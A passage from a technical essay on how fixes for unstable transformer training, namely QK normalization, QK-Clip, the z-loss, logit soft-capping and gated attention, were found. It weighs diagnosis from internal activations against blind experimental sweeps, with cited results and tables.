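These results conflict with the report on kexue.fm that lowering the learning rates for queries and keys did not help. Scale and duration may explain the difference. The Kimi developers worked with models of more than 100 billion parameters, and their final model's logits did not reach the threshold until about step 7,000. Anson and Aitchison stopped after 5,000 steps. A sweep on small, short runs could have picked a setting that later failed in the large run.

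A more surprising alternative appeared in June 2026. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, showed that MLA had never been incompatible with QK normalization. Let $c$ be the short vector stored for an earlier token and $W$ the matrix that would turn it into a key. Normalization divides the key $cW$ by its root-mean-square size $S_k$ and multiplies it by the learned scale $g$, which here has one number per entry. Leaving out the usual factor $1/\sqrt{d}$, the score for a query $q$ is

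$$q \cdot \frac{(cW) \odot g}{S_k} = \frac{1}{S_k} \left[ (q \odot g) W^{\top} \right] \cdot c$$

The part in square brackets depends only on the current query and on fixed weights. So the model can still use the short vector if it also stores one number, $1/S_k$, for each token and group of heads. In a test on one layer of a large model, this increased the stored data by 2.8% and slowed generation by less than 2%.

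Han and colleagues then trained two 400-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, identical except that one used QK normalization and the other QK-Clip. The normalized model had a lower training loss throughout, and its average benchmark accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 44.8% for the QK-Clip model. When they deliberately set the learning rate too high, the QK-Clip run broke down at step 884 and the normalized run did not. Both models are far smaller than Kimi K2, and nobody has shown the same advantage at a trillion parameters.

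A missing piece of algebra had therefore kept QK normalization out of MLA, and no measurement of activations would have supplied it. The Kimi developers' measurements were still valuable because they led to a method that worked in July 2025, eleven months before the algebra was published. But the measurements did not necessarily save eleven months. Without QK-Clip, more people would have had a reason to look for another way to normalize keys, and a team could also have given up MLA or gone back to Adam.

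### Logits that grow despite normalization

By 2026, many developers used QK normalization from the start, and they now inspected models to find out why logits sometimes grew anyway. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* describes a model whose developers had copied the normalization of an existing open model, OLMo-3-7B, which treats all the heads in a layer as one long vector. Attention logits kept rising, and the size of the gradient began to spike.

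To find the cause, they compared Adam with Muon and then changed only the normalization. An ordinary baseline model trained with Muon showed the same growth, so their unusual architecture was not the cause. They concluded that the problem came from combining whole-layer normalization with Muon, whose updates couple the heads. Switching to per-head normalization stopped the growth.

Measuring the heads led the team to a specific and plausible explanation, but the final comparison was a small sweep. A team could have switched from whole-layer to per-head normalization without any theory of Muon, since both versions were already in use. It is less clear whether the right version would have had the lower loss. The researchers judged the variants by the size of the logits, queries and keys. They kept the whole-layer version in their main 8.9-billion-parameter run for a fair comparison with OLMo-3-7B.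 Despite the fault, that run succeeded, training on 5.73 trillion tokens and ending its first stage with a loss 0.091 below OLMo's.

*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* gives a stronger reason to look inside the model. In training without QK normalization, the attention scales grew, and then the gradient and the loss rose abruptly. With normalization, the learned scales still grew in one layer, but the loss stayed nearly flat and the gradient grew only later. For a long stretch, the run would have looked healthy to someone without internal diagnostics.

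They removed the learned scales from QK normalization, leaving each head with a single adjustable factor and using weight decay to keep it small. They had also tried normalizing the output of attention, which made training stable but reduced accuracy in short tests, so they dropped it. Internal measurements revealed the problem and a likely place to fix it, and ordinary accuracy scores helped them choose between the remedies.

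Large logits can also be a false alarm, and a team that treated every logit above 100 as an emergency would have spent time on models that did not need fixing. The 7-billion-parameter model in *MUON-RT* trained normally despite its enormous logits. They came from attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on one token regardless of its content. Constant terms added to the queries and keys produced the high scores. kexue.fm also reports exploding logits in the finished DeepSeek-V3, a large model trained with Adam. In a smaller model from the Kimi developers, the largest logit rose to 120 and then came down by itself.

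### Would a sweep have been enough?

The best argument for a sweep is that the failure at 8 billion parameters was easy to see and quick to reproduce, because the loss diverged after a few thousand steps. At the same batch size, a 5,000-step test on an 8-billion-parameter model would use about 1% of the compute of the final 22-billion-parameter run, so ten tests would use about 10%. That is acceptable for a team that otherwise couldn't train the model at all.

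QK normalization was also a natural candidate. Henry and colleagues had published it more than two years earlier, and normalization is one of the first things engineers try when a network trains poorly. A transformer block has only a handful of places to put it. The developers of Marin 32B, an open language model, later added QK normalization partway through a run troubled by loss spikes. A searcher also did not need to find this particular fix, because several others would have helped, including soft-capping, lower learning rates for the queries and keys, and Zhai's constraint on the weights.

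The long delay, however, suggests that looking inside the model mattered. QK normalization was published in October 2020, but it became a common remedy for divergence only after researchers had linked divergence to attention logits. The main contribution of the diagnosis was to connect a published method with the problem. The team that trained OPT in 2022 dealt with repeated divergence by restarting the run, although its trouble may have had a different cause. Part of the delay, though, was simply because image researchers had not trained a comparable model of 8 billion parameters before, so they had not yet encountered this failure.

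A sweep would also have had to test the fix on failing runs. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, QK normalization lowered the validation loss from 4.19 to 4.10 at 190 million parameters. It made no difference at 760 million and 1 billion, and at 7 billion the loss was 2.90 with it and 2.89 without. The models trained without it did not diverge in any of these comparisons. A team that ranked changes by their effect on stable runs of moderate-sized models could easily have discarded QK normalization.

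The same paper shows that inspection can still lead to improvements after a run is stable. To keep the information about length that normalization discards, Tao and colleagues designed a replacement called QK-MAP. It passes the input $x$ of the attention layer through a learned matrix $W_p$ and offset $b_p$, takes cosines and sines, and builds the queries and keys from the result:

$$\Phi(x) = \big[\cos(xW_p + b_p), \; \sin(xW_p + b_p)\big]$$

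The squares of each cosine and its matching sine add up to 1, so $\Phi(x)$ always has the same length. A longer input changes the pattern of the entries of $\Phi(x)$. QK-MAP had the lowest loss at all five model sizes, with a validation loss of 2.86 at 7 billion parameters. It is a much less obvious candidate for a sweep than another normalization layer. However, the argument for it came mostly from the attention formula, and the measurements of trained models served to check that argument.

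In the original failure, the diagnosis pointed the team to an existing fix, so they didn't have to test others. Without the diagnosis, a competent team with the same failing run would probably still have found QK normalization, or something equally good, by trying normalization in different places. The case for inspection is stronger for per-head clipping and for the runaway scales in Kumo Tabular, where the loss was little or no help in choosing a fix.

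## z-loss and logit soft-capping: older techniques put to a new use

The formulas behind the z-loss and logit soft-capping are older than the failures they now prevent. Researchers used the z-loss formula to speed up a translation system and the soft-capping formula to make a route-planning program try more options. Neither group was dealing with a diverging model. Somebody later had to realize that the same formulas would stabilize a large training run, and measuring activations is only one way to reach that idea.

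### A penalty that made translation faster

Devlin, Zbib and colleagues (2014), in *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, wanted to use a neural network inside a translation system that looked up about 1,200 probabilities for every word it translated. To get one probability, the network had to compute a score for each of the 32,000 words in its vocabulary, because the softmax divides by $Z$, the sum of the exponentials of all the scores.

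If $\log Z$ were always zero, each score would already be a log-probability, and the system could skip the other 31,999. Devlin and colleagues couldn't guarantee that, but they could encourage it by training the network to maximize

$$\log p_{\text{correct}} - \alpha \log^2 Z$$

This is the z-loss with the signs reversed. They called the method self-normalization. They also initialized every output bias to $\log(1/32{,}000)$, about −10.4, so the 32,000 exponentials added up to roughly 1 before training began.

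Without the penalty, $\log Z$ was off by 5.02 on average. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the average error fell to 0.68, while the log-probability of the correct word hardly changed, from −1.82 to −1.83. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 cut the error to 0.28 but lowered the log-probability to −1.91, so they chose 0.1. A single processor thread could then do 1,500 lookups a second instead of 110.

To keep training stable, Devlin and colleagues clipped each weight update to between −0.1 and 0.1. They presented the penalty on $\log Z$ only as a way to save time, so a reader in 2014 with a diverging network would have copied the clipping rather than the penalty.

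### How the penalty reached PaLM

The penalty reappeared in Mesh TensorFlow, a 2018 Google library for splitting large models across many processors. A code comment in T5X, a Google library from 2023, lists two uses for it. The newer use is to keep logits from drifting so far from zero that bfloat16 rounding errors become unacceptable. The other is the original aim of Devlin's group, to make the logits behave like normalized log-probabilities. The comment is too recent to prove why the Mesh TensorFlow programmers included the penalty.

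In 2022 Google applied the z-loss to the output logits of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model. The coefficient was 0.0001, a thousandth of the one in the translation system. The reason for using the z-loss had also changed. According to *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026), the PaLM team reported that keeping $\log Z$ near its target made training more stable.

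The z-loss penalty predates PaLM, though later papers often treat PaLM as its origin. *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022), published two months before PaLM, adapted its version from the Mesh TensorFlow code. Chen and colleagues, in an October 2026 study of rounding in the output layer, credit the PaLM team with both noticing the growth of output logits and introducing the penalty. They may well be right that the team noticed the growth.

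These projects share authors. Jacob Devlin was first author on the 2014 paper and also co-wrote the PaLM paper. Noam Shazeer was first author on the Mesh TensorFlow paper and co-wrote both *ST-MoE* and the PaLM paper. The repeated appearances of the penalty are therefore not independent discoveries, and they are weak evidence of how soon an outside team would have found it.

PaLM made the z-loss well known, but it was only a partial remedy, because PaLM's training still had loss spikes. According to Rybakov and colleagues, the developers handled each spike by going back to about 100 steps before it and skipping the next 200 to 500 batches of data.

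### What the ordinary loss cannot show

The gradient explains why a team watching only the loss would miss the drift that the z-loss corrects. For an output logit $y_i$,

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial y_i} = p_i - t_i + 2\lambda \log Z \, p_i$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the $t_i$, so when we sum over the vocabulary the first two terms cancel and only $2\lambda \log Z$ remains. Any pull on the shared level of the logits therefore comes from the z-loss, in proportion to the drift. With $\lambda$ at 0.0001, the total pull is 0.0024 when $\log Z$ is 12 and 0.02 when it is 100.

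Kim concludes that the ordinary loss cannot reveal a shared drift in the logits, whereas the z-loss changes directly with it. A team that adds the penalty and logs it therefore also gets an internal diagnostic. *PLaMo-100B* (2024), a report on a 100-billion-parameter Japanese language model, describes this as the z-loss's main benefit. The team wasn't sure that the z-loss had made training more stable, but when something went wrong, such as a bug, it often changed more than the other losses or the benchmark scores did.

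*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on another open model, describes a similar case. Two implementations of the z-loss computed the same value from the same logits but produced different gradients. The developers found no effect on the ordinary loss or on benchmark scores, but as a precaution they went back to the point where the two versions diverged and retrained from there. The case doesn't clearly favor either internal diagnostics or blind search, because the internal measurement exposed a real discrepancy that may not have mattered.

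Both teams adopted the z-loss because earlier papers recommended it. After PaLM used it, few developers had reason to look for their own fix.

### The stability study in ST-MoE

A mixture-of-experts model has a softmax in every router as well as at its output, and such models diverge more often than ordinary transformers. Google's researchers had learned this when a large model of this kind developed instabilities that had not appeared in smaller tests.

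Zoph and colleagues wanted to compare remedies for unstable training, but small models rarely failed and large ones cost too much to train repeatedly. They chose a mid-sized model with 32 experts and about as much computation per token as the existing T5-XL model. They trained it on multilingual text because that made failures more common. They ran the unmodified model with six random seeds and tested each of six remedies with three seeds. Each run lasted 20,000 steps.

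| Version | Stable runs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4 of 6 | −1.755 |
| Router z-loss | 3 of 3 | −1.741 |
| Random noise of up to 1% on the router's input | 3 of 3 | −1.777 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off activations) | 3 of 3 | −1.822 |
| No GEGLU (a feed-forward layer that multiplies two signals) | 3 of 3 | −1.849 |
| No learned scales in the normalization layers | 3 of 3 | −2.020 |
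| Tight clipping of weight updates | 3 of 3 | −4.206 |

Quality is minus the loss on English text, so numbers closer to zero are better. Every remedy stabilized all its runs, but this is weak evidence because two thirds of the untreated runs were also stable. The perfect scores are also partly due to selection, since Zoph and colleagues left looser clipping out of the table because it did not work reliably.

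The remedies differed in how much they reduced quality. Removing GEGLU lowered the score by slightly more than 0.090, which is the improvement another of the group's experiments got from tripling the size of a model without experts. With tight clipping, the model barely learned. The router z-loss was the only remedy that did not lower the score. It scored slightly higher than the unmodified model, but the difference is within the variation between seeds, which was about 0.02 for both.

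Zoph and colleagues selected the router z-loss by blind empirical search. They counted divergences and compared losses, and they chose its coefficient, 0.001, in the same way from a sweep. A team with no access to the router's logits could have made the same choices from the same table.

Somebody had to think of each candidate on the list. The idea of adding noise came partly from Nassim Taleb's book *Antifragile*, which argues that some systems improve when disturbed, and partly from the observation that fine-tuning, which uses dropout, was rarely unstable. The idea of removing GEGLU and the learned scales came from a suspicion about operations that multiply numbers without adding many together. The router z-loss came with an argument about arithmetic.

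### An argument from number formats

The argument starts from rounding error in bfloat16, which stores 7 binary digits after a number's leading digit, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format. Rounding errors in bfloat16 are therefore $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times as large. They also grow with the size of the number. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1/64 apart between 2 and 4, 1 apart between 128 and 256, and 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048.

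These errors matter because the softmax exponentiates the logits. An error of $\varepsilon$ in a logit multiplies its exponential by $e^{\varepsilon}$, however large the logit is, so an error of 0.5 changes the exponential by a factor of 1.65. The earlier example, in which bfloat16 rounds a logit of 128.5 to 128 and cuts its probability by 36%, comes from Zoph and colleagues.

An error of that size in a router changes how much each expert contributes, because the router multiplies each expert's output by its probability. It can also change whether a token goes to a second expert, because the router compares the second expert's probability with a threshold.

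The diagnosis was that the number format is imprecise for large logits, so the remedy is to keep them small. The same reasoning favours a penalty over clipping, because a penalty trains the network to produce small logits in the first place. Clipping acts after rounding has already introduced an error, and it adds another by changing the logit's value.

The argument has a gap because these routers already computed their probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic, and Zoph and colleagues found that this was not enough for reliable training at the largest scales. In the 32-bit format, the spacing between neighbouring numbers doesn't reach 1 until about 8 million. The 128.5 example therefore can't explain the failure of such a router unless rounding in the 16-bit parts of the network had already affected the logits it received. That is plausible, since the model stored its activations in bfloat16, but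 the stability study did not test it.

Reasoning from the number format is a third way of finding a fix, besides looking inside a failing model and trying things blindly. Anyone who knows the bfloat16 format can tell without running a network that it cannot represent 128.5. If they also know that a softmax contains exponentials, they can work out that large logits are dangerous and guess that a known penalty on $\log Z$ would help. Teams in the blind-search scenario could still have reasoned like this, because they would still know how computers represent numbers even without internal measurements.

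Reasoning of this kind produces bad candidates as well as good ones. The argument for noise also sounded reasonable, but the sweep showed that both kinds of noise lowered quality.

Zoph and colleagues also tried the z-loss penalty on attention logits, and they report in a footnote that it made training more stable without harming quality. Their paper came out in February 2022, a year before the Google image researchers published QK normalization as a fix for runaway attention logits. This adds to the evidence that researchers could have found more than one workable fix for that failure.

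### Testing the rounding argument

Chen and colleagues supplied the test for output logits in 2026. They first sharpened the puzzle. Let $e_i$ be the output weights for token $i$ and $\mu$ their average over the vocabulary. The gradient that the output layer passes back to the rest of the network is

$$\sum_i (p_i - t_i)\, e_i = \sum_i (p_i - t_i)(e_i - \mu)$$

The two sides are equal because the differences $p_i - t_i$ sum to zero. The shared drift therefore affects neither the gradients nor the predictions, and only rounding can make it harmful.

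Chen and colleagues then measured the rounding error in the output logits. At regular intervals, they recomputed the logits in 32-bit arithmetic from the same activations and compared them with the bfloat16 logits. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each late failure. Runs with lower precision also failed at lower learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.01, all five runs with a pure bfloat16 output layer failed, while none of the five with the usual mixture of formats did.

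They then sorted the remedies. Several only postponed the trouble:

- **Skipping batches.** The researchers skipped any batch whose loss was far above the recent average and restored an earlier state of the optimizer. The sudden spikes came back soon afterwards. PaLM's developers had used a similar method, and had found that the same batches caused no spike when they replayed them from a different point in training.
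- **Weight decay.** Shrinking the weights a little at every step made the late failures come later.
- **A corrected softmax.** Another group had designed a version of the loss calculation that avoids a rounding error in the gradient. With a pure bfloat16 output layer, all five runs that used it still failed, only later. With mixed formats none failed within 16 billion tokens, but the logits and the rounding error kept growing.

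Four remedies prevented the late failures in the small models: a 32-bit output layer, the z-loss, subtracting the average output weight after every step, and training the output layer with plain gradient steps plus momentum instead of Adam. The 32-bit layer is the most direct but takes the most compute, because the output layer is one of the model's largest multiplications. The others add little compute, and all of them kept the rounding error small.

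The z-loss does not prevent every failure, though. A separate set of models had no learned scales in their normalization layers, which makes sudden spikes more likely. In this set, the 162-million-parameter model with the z-loss failed at learning rates of 0.21 and above, and the 404-million-parameter model with the z-loss failed at 0.25 and above. Runs with momentum on the output layer did not fail at any rate up to 0.3. These rates are far higher than those used in normal runs.

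The momentum method came from theory. Adam's rescaling causes the drift, and adding momentum to plain gradient steps does not bring the drift back. Earlier researchers had tried the method with a momentum setting of 0.9 and found it slightly worse than their own alternative. Chen and colleagues made it competitive through an ordinary sweep, in which raising the setting to 0.99 gave a lower loss at every learning rate and both model sizes.

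This explanation came at least four years after Google's researchers began using the z-loss for stability, so it cannot have helped anyone find that fix sooner. The new remedy it led to, momentum, is only modestly better. At a learning rate of 0.15, momentum and the z-loss both averaged a loss of 3.644 over five seeds in the smaller model. In the larger model, momentum averaged 3.178 and the z-loss 3.214.

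A blind search could also have found that the z-loss helps, if its runs were long enough. Chen and colleagues cite tests by the developers of Marin, who removed one feature of their training recipe at a time and saw results get substantially worse without the z-loss. Short runs would have been misleading, because the shorter runs of the 28-million-parameter models ended before the severe failures appeared, and at 404 million parameters a run that later failed had nearly the same loss as a healthy one for most of training. Measuring the logits was probably not needed to invent the z-loss, and is most useful here as an early warning.

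### A cap from reinforcement learning

Soft-capping has a shorter history. In 2016 Irwan Bello and colleagues trained a network by trial and error to plan short routes, and passed its scores for the next stop through a scaled tanh to encourage exploration. With a cap of $c$, no option can be more than $e^{2c}$ times as likely as another, so every option keeps some chance of being chosen. Bello later co-wrote *ST-MoE*, which argues against clipping logits.

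Rybakov and colleagues trace soft-capping to that work and to Gemma 2, released in 2024. In their learning-rate sweep, soft-capping did far better than halving all the scores, a simpler way to keep them down.

The halved version converged at 0.008 but diverged at 0.02, probably because training can undo a fixed factor. If the query and key weights each grow by 41%, the scores double, which cancels the halving. A cap still limits the scores however much the weights grow.

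The cap and QK normalization were similarly stable but differed in quality. Rybakov and colleagues trained the most stable versions on 200 billion tokens at a normal learning rate and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, with a margin of error of 0.1.

| Version | Highest stable learning rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.006 | 11.19 |
| Soft-capping | 0.04 | 11.24 |
| QK normalization | 0.04 | 10.84 |
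| Both | 0.06 | 11.00 |
| Normalizing queries, keys and values after their layer instead of before it | 0.06 | 10.85 |

Soft-capping did not change perplexity, while QK normalization lowered it by 0.35, or about 0.03 in loss. The version in the last row was as stable as the combination and needed no cap. These results come from one model size and one random seed, so small differences mean little, but the gap between soft-capping and QK normalization is well outside the margin of error.

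Gemma 3, released in 2025, replaced soft-capping with QK normalization. A team could have justified that change from these two columns, without knowing anything about the logits.

One argument against soft-capping does depend on looking inside: the Kimi developers' objection that scores can keep growing before the cap is applied. The slope of the capping function shows how this could happen:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\, c \tanh(s/c) = 1 - \tanh^2(s/c)$$

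With a cap of 50, a score of 12 still passes back 94% of its gradient, but a score of 100 passes back 7%, a score of 200 about 0.1%, and a score of 400 less than a millionth. Once a score is far beyond the cap, its own gradient can barely lower it or raise it. It keeps growing only if something else enlarges the weights, such as gradients from other tokens whose scores are still within range.

To check this, a team would have to log the scores before the cap, because neither the loss nor the capped scores, which never exceed 50, would show the growth. The growth would matter most where the uncapped scores are in bfloat16, because the cap is applied after rounding and can't restore the lost precision.

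How much harm this does in practice is uncertain. Despite the objection, soft-capping output logits worked well in tests by Stollenwerk and colleagues. They trained models of five sizes, from 16 to 221 million parameters, over a thousandfold range of learning rates. At every size, the loss depended less on the learning rate with a cap of 30 than with the z-loss, and the capped models had no significant instabilities. They argue that capping treats a symptom of the shared drift of the output weights. Their own method removes that drift directly, and it was about as stable as the cap in the same tests.

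## Gated attention: reached once by diagnosis and once by a sweep

Gated attention is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the value of looking inside a model, because two groups arrived at it by different methods. In 2023, three researchers at the chip company Qualcomm derived a gate from measurements of activations. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team chose one from more than 30 variants by comparing perplexity and benchmark scores. Neither group was trying to stabilize training. The Qualcomm researchers wanted models that could run in 8-bit arithmetic, and the Qwen team wanted to know how much gates contribute to a model's quality.

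### From outliers to a gate

Converting a trained model to low-precision numbers lets it run with less memory and compute, but 8 bits allow only 256 different values, which must cover the whole range of the activations. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, measured that range in BERT, an older language model with 109 million parameters. The largest activations from its attention layers were about 735. If 256 evenly spaced values run from −735 to 735, neighbouring values are 5.8 apart, and an activation of 1 rounds to zero.

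To find out where the outliers came from, they recorded every activation more than six standard deviations from the mean in two late layers. Over 97% of the outliers occurred at full stops, commas and the marker that separates sentences. The position in the activation vector with the most outliers belonged to one attention head, so they examined that head's attention maps. The head gave almost all its attention to those same tokens, whose value vectors were close to zero, so its output was close to zero too.

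A transformer keeps a running total of activations for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that total. Sometimes the best thing for a head to add is nothing. An ungated head can't do this directly, because it always returns some average of the values. Bondarenko and colleagues proposed that the outliers follow from this limitation:

1. A head with nothing useful to add puts nearly all its weight on a few uninformative tokens with tiny values.
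2. The weights on all other tokens must then be close to zero, which requires a large gap between the scores. Making those weights ten times smaller takes another 2.3 points of gap, and making them exactly zero would take an infinite one.
3. Normalization shrinks large activations on their way to the queries and keys, so the preceding layer has to produce enormous ones to leave a big enough gap.
4. Because the softmax never outputs an exact zero, the gradient keeps pushing the outliers up for as long as training continues.

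They found a similar pattern in an image model, with patches of plain background in place of punctuation.

If this account is right, a head that can output zero without a huge gap should not need outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two ways of allowing that. One was a clipped softmax, which stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(s)+\gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\ \gamma \le 0$$

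With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, every attention weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero and passes back no gradient. In BERT, this reduced the largest activation from 735 to 20. When the weights were stretched only at the top, so that they could reach exactly 1 but not 0, the largest activation was 741. This is good evidence for the proposed cause, because only the change that allowed exact zeros removed the outliers.

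The other change was a sigmoid gate on each head's output. The gate is one number per head and token, which a single linear layer computes from that head's share of the token's activations. In BERT, it added less than 0.009% to the parameter count.

The table gives each model's result at normal precision, then after conversion to 8 bits. Lower perplexity and higher accuracy are better.

| Model | Standard | Clipped softmax | Gated |
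|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 109 million (perplexity) | 4.49 → 1,294 | 4.39 → 4.52 | 4.45 → 4.65 |
| OPT, 125 million (perplexity) | 15.84 → 21.18 | 16.29 → 37.20 | 15.55 → 16.02 |
| OPT, 350 million (perplexity) | 13.19 → 37.52 | not tested | 13.01 → 14.42 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion (perplexity) | 12.13 → 990 | not tested | 12.21 → 29.95 |
| Image model, 22 million (accuracy, %) | 80.75 → 69.24 | 80.89 → 79.77 | 81.01 → 79.82 |

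The gate reduced the performance lost in the conversion for every model. The clipped softmax, which followed from the same diagnosis, made the small OPT model worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. They needed a small sweep to decide how far open the gates should be at the start of training, since gates that began almost fully open left the outliers in place. The diagnosis led to two good candidates, but they needed experiments to choose between them and make the gate work.

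The gains were small at normal precision, and the gated model was slightly worse at 1.3 billion parameters. Bondarenko and colleagues were cautious about claiming any general improvement. Their main experiments compared accuracy and outliers, not loss spikes or learning rates, so a reader in 2023 would have taken the gate for a compression technique.

### A puzzle in an ablation

The Qwen team's sweep began with a result about a different method. *SwitchHead* (Csordás, Piękos and colleagues, 2023) had applied mixture-of-experts to attention to save compute and memory. Each head has several versions of its value and output matrices. A sigmoid score determines which versions the head uses and also multiplies their results. A 262-million-parameter SwitchHead model matched the perplexity of a standard one with 44% of the compute and 27% of the memory.

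Qiu and colleagues tried versions of this method in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 6.026. Perplexity fell to 5.870 with eight value experts, two of them active for each token, to 5.820 with four experts, all of them active, and to 5.808 with a single expert. With one expert, there is no choice to make, so the sigmoid score only scales the values. The perplexities alone were therefore enough to suggest that the benefit came from the scaling and not from the choice of experts.

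Csordás and colleagues had come close to the same component two years earlier. In an early version, they multiplied each head's output by a sigmoid score and kept only the heads with the highest scores. If they had kept all the heads, this would have been a gate after attention with one number per head. The version worked in preliminary tests, but they dropped it because it was hard to turn into savings of time or memory, which shows how a blind search can discard a useful component if researchers measure the wrong benefit.

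### Five places for a gate

Qiu and colleagues then put gates at five points in the attention layer and trained each version on 400 billion tokens. To check that a gate does more than add parameters, they also trained ungated models enlarged in other ways.

| Version | Parameters added (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 6.026 |
| Gate on the queries | 201 | 5.981 |
| Gate on the keys | 25 | 6.016 |
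| Gate on the values | 25 | 5.820 |
| Gate on each head's output, after attention | 201 | 5.761 |
| Gate on the layer's final output, after the heads are combined | 100 | 6.017 |
| No gate, eight key-value heads instead of four | 50 | 5.979 |
| No gate, 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 | 5.953 |
| No gate, four extra experts | 400 | 5.964 |

The gate after attention lowered perplexity by 0.265. Four extra experts added twice as many parameters but lowered it by only 0.062, so model size does not explain the gain. The gate also raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. Adding the gate's signal to the head's output instead of multiplying by it gave a perplexity of 5.821, and sharing one set of gate values across all the heads gave 5.801.

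A smaller version of the gate used one value per head instead of one for every entry of the head's output. It added only 1.6 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 5.792, almost 90% of the full gain. This gate is nearly the same as the one in *Quantizable Transformers*, but it is computed from all of a token's activations instead of one head's share. A team that had scaled up that 2023 design would probably have got most of the benefit.

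### Fewer loss spikes and higher learning rates

Qiu and colleagues also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models without experts, some on 3.5 trillion tokens. They saw fewer spikes in the gated model's loss curve, so they tested harder conditions, with 48 layers instead of 28, higher learning rates and, in the longer runs, larger batches. They narrowed other layers in the gated models to keep parameter counts equal.

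| Training data | Learning rate | Perplexity without gate | Perplexity with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion tokens | 0.004 | 7.421 | 7.288 |
| 400 billion tokens | 0.008 | 9.195 | 7.325 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.0053 | 7.363 | 7.101 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.008 | diverged | 7.078 |

At the highest learning rate, the ungated model diverged in the longer run and did much worse in the shorter one. The gated model trained normally in both. The higher rate improved its MMLU score in both runs, but improved its perplexity only in the longer one.

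Sandwich normalization, a 2021 method that normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, also prevented the failure. With it, the ungated model trained on 400 billion tokens at the highest learning rate reached a perplexity of 7.407, about the same as the untreated model at half that rate. A team could have rescued the run with this older method, but it would have missed the gate's improvement in quality.

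The Qualcomm researchers had developed a gate from their diagnosis by 2023, but the stabilizing effect of gates on training was found through the sweep. The researchers' gate would have helped with unstable runs, but they had no particular reason to try it on one. As with QK normalization and the z-loss, the formula existed before it was used as a stability fix.

### What the measurements explained afterwards

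Once they had the results, Qiu and colleagues looked inside the models. On average, the ungated model put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, whatever that token was. The first token acts as an attention sink, as punctuation does in BERT. With the gate, its share fell to 4.8%, and the largest activations, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. The gate's average value was only 0.116, so it blocked most of the heads' output.

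Qiu and colleagues proposed two reasons for the lower perplexity. One is that without a gate, the value and output matrices multiply into a single linear step, so a gate between them lets the layer compute more complicated functions. This would explain why a gate on the final output, after both matrices, did almost nothing. The other is that the gate can shut off irrelevant results. When the researchers restricted its values to between 0.5 and 1, so it could never close, perplexity was 5.900 and the first token again received 45.1% of the attention.

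Their explanation for the improved stability was less successful. They suggested that smaller activations reduce rounding errors in bfloat16. If so, limiting the activations directly should also help. They clipped the output of every layer to ±300 and then to ±100, but the model still had trouble converging at a learning rate of 0.008.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for this failure. Normalization divides a token's activations by their overall size, so a single outlier can shrink all the others. If 4,000 activations have size 1 and one more has size 1,000, the outlier makes the 4,000 about 16 times smaller after normalization. Clipping takes away this way of scaling activations down, whereas a gate scales them down directly. In the paper's 2-billion-parameter models, clipping activations at 100 made the ungated model diverge.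 The gated model still converged with a limit of 10, and its loss rose by only 0.003. These results are much better evidence than the earlier measurements, and they support the main idea behind the Qualcomm gate.

A separate set of experiments supports the same idea but makes blind search look less reliable. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a 2026 study of attention sinks and very large activations, found that gates that depended on the current activations removed both, while gates that depended only on a token's position or identity left strong sinks. The successful gates had little effect on perplexity, so a sweep that ranked variants by loss in that setting might well have missed them.

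Researchers still can't fully explain why gating works. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, says that how gates prevent sinks during training is poorly understood. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), published in November, still treats it as an open question how a gate suppresses sinks without shrinking everything else equally. It proposes that the gate weakens the gradients passing through the values of sink tokens. By then, developers had been using gated attention in large models for about a year.

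### How blind was the sweep?

The sweep started from an odd result in a table of perplexities, and the team could have chosen the winner from perplexity and benchmark scores alone. The list of candidates also looks like the product of a blind search. A team working from the Qualcomm diagnosis would have wanted a way to silence a head and would have had little reason to gate queries or keys, because those gates change where a head attends but can't silence it.

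However, Qiu and colleagues knew the earlier work by the time they published, since they cite *Quantizable Transformers* as the closest study to their own and discuss several papers on attention sinks. It is unclear from the paper whether they read these before or after choosing where to put the gates. The earlier work could at least have guided their later analysis, because attention to the first token is the standard measure of a sink.

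Thinking of a gate did not require any of that literature. Recurrent networks had used gates since 1997, and the feed-forward layers of many language models contain them. Another group had already put a gate on the output of softmax attention in the Forgetting Transformer and reported better performance. A team that knew only about common network components could have written the same list of candidates. The sweep is therefore good evidence that people can recognize this gate without internal measurements, and fairly good evidence that they can think of it without them, though it is not a fully independent rediscovery.

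The comparison between the groups is also uneven because the Qwen team had a larger budget. It could afford to train many 15-billion-parameter variants, while Qualcomm's largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. The Qualcomm researchers could not have afforded a sweep on this scale, but they might have discovered the effect on stability themselves with the Qwen team's budget.

### The gate in AlphaFold 2

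A similar gate was already in public use in 2021 in AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Its network uses attention to compare related proteins. *Toward the appropriate interpretation of Alphafold2* describes a gate that is computed from the same input as the queries and filters the values. According to the blog post *Inside AlphaFold2*, the gate is a sigmoid that multiplies the attention output entry by entry. The best variant in the Qwen sweep uses the same operation.

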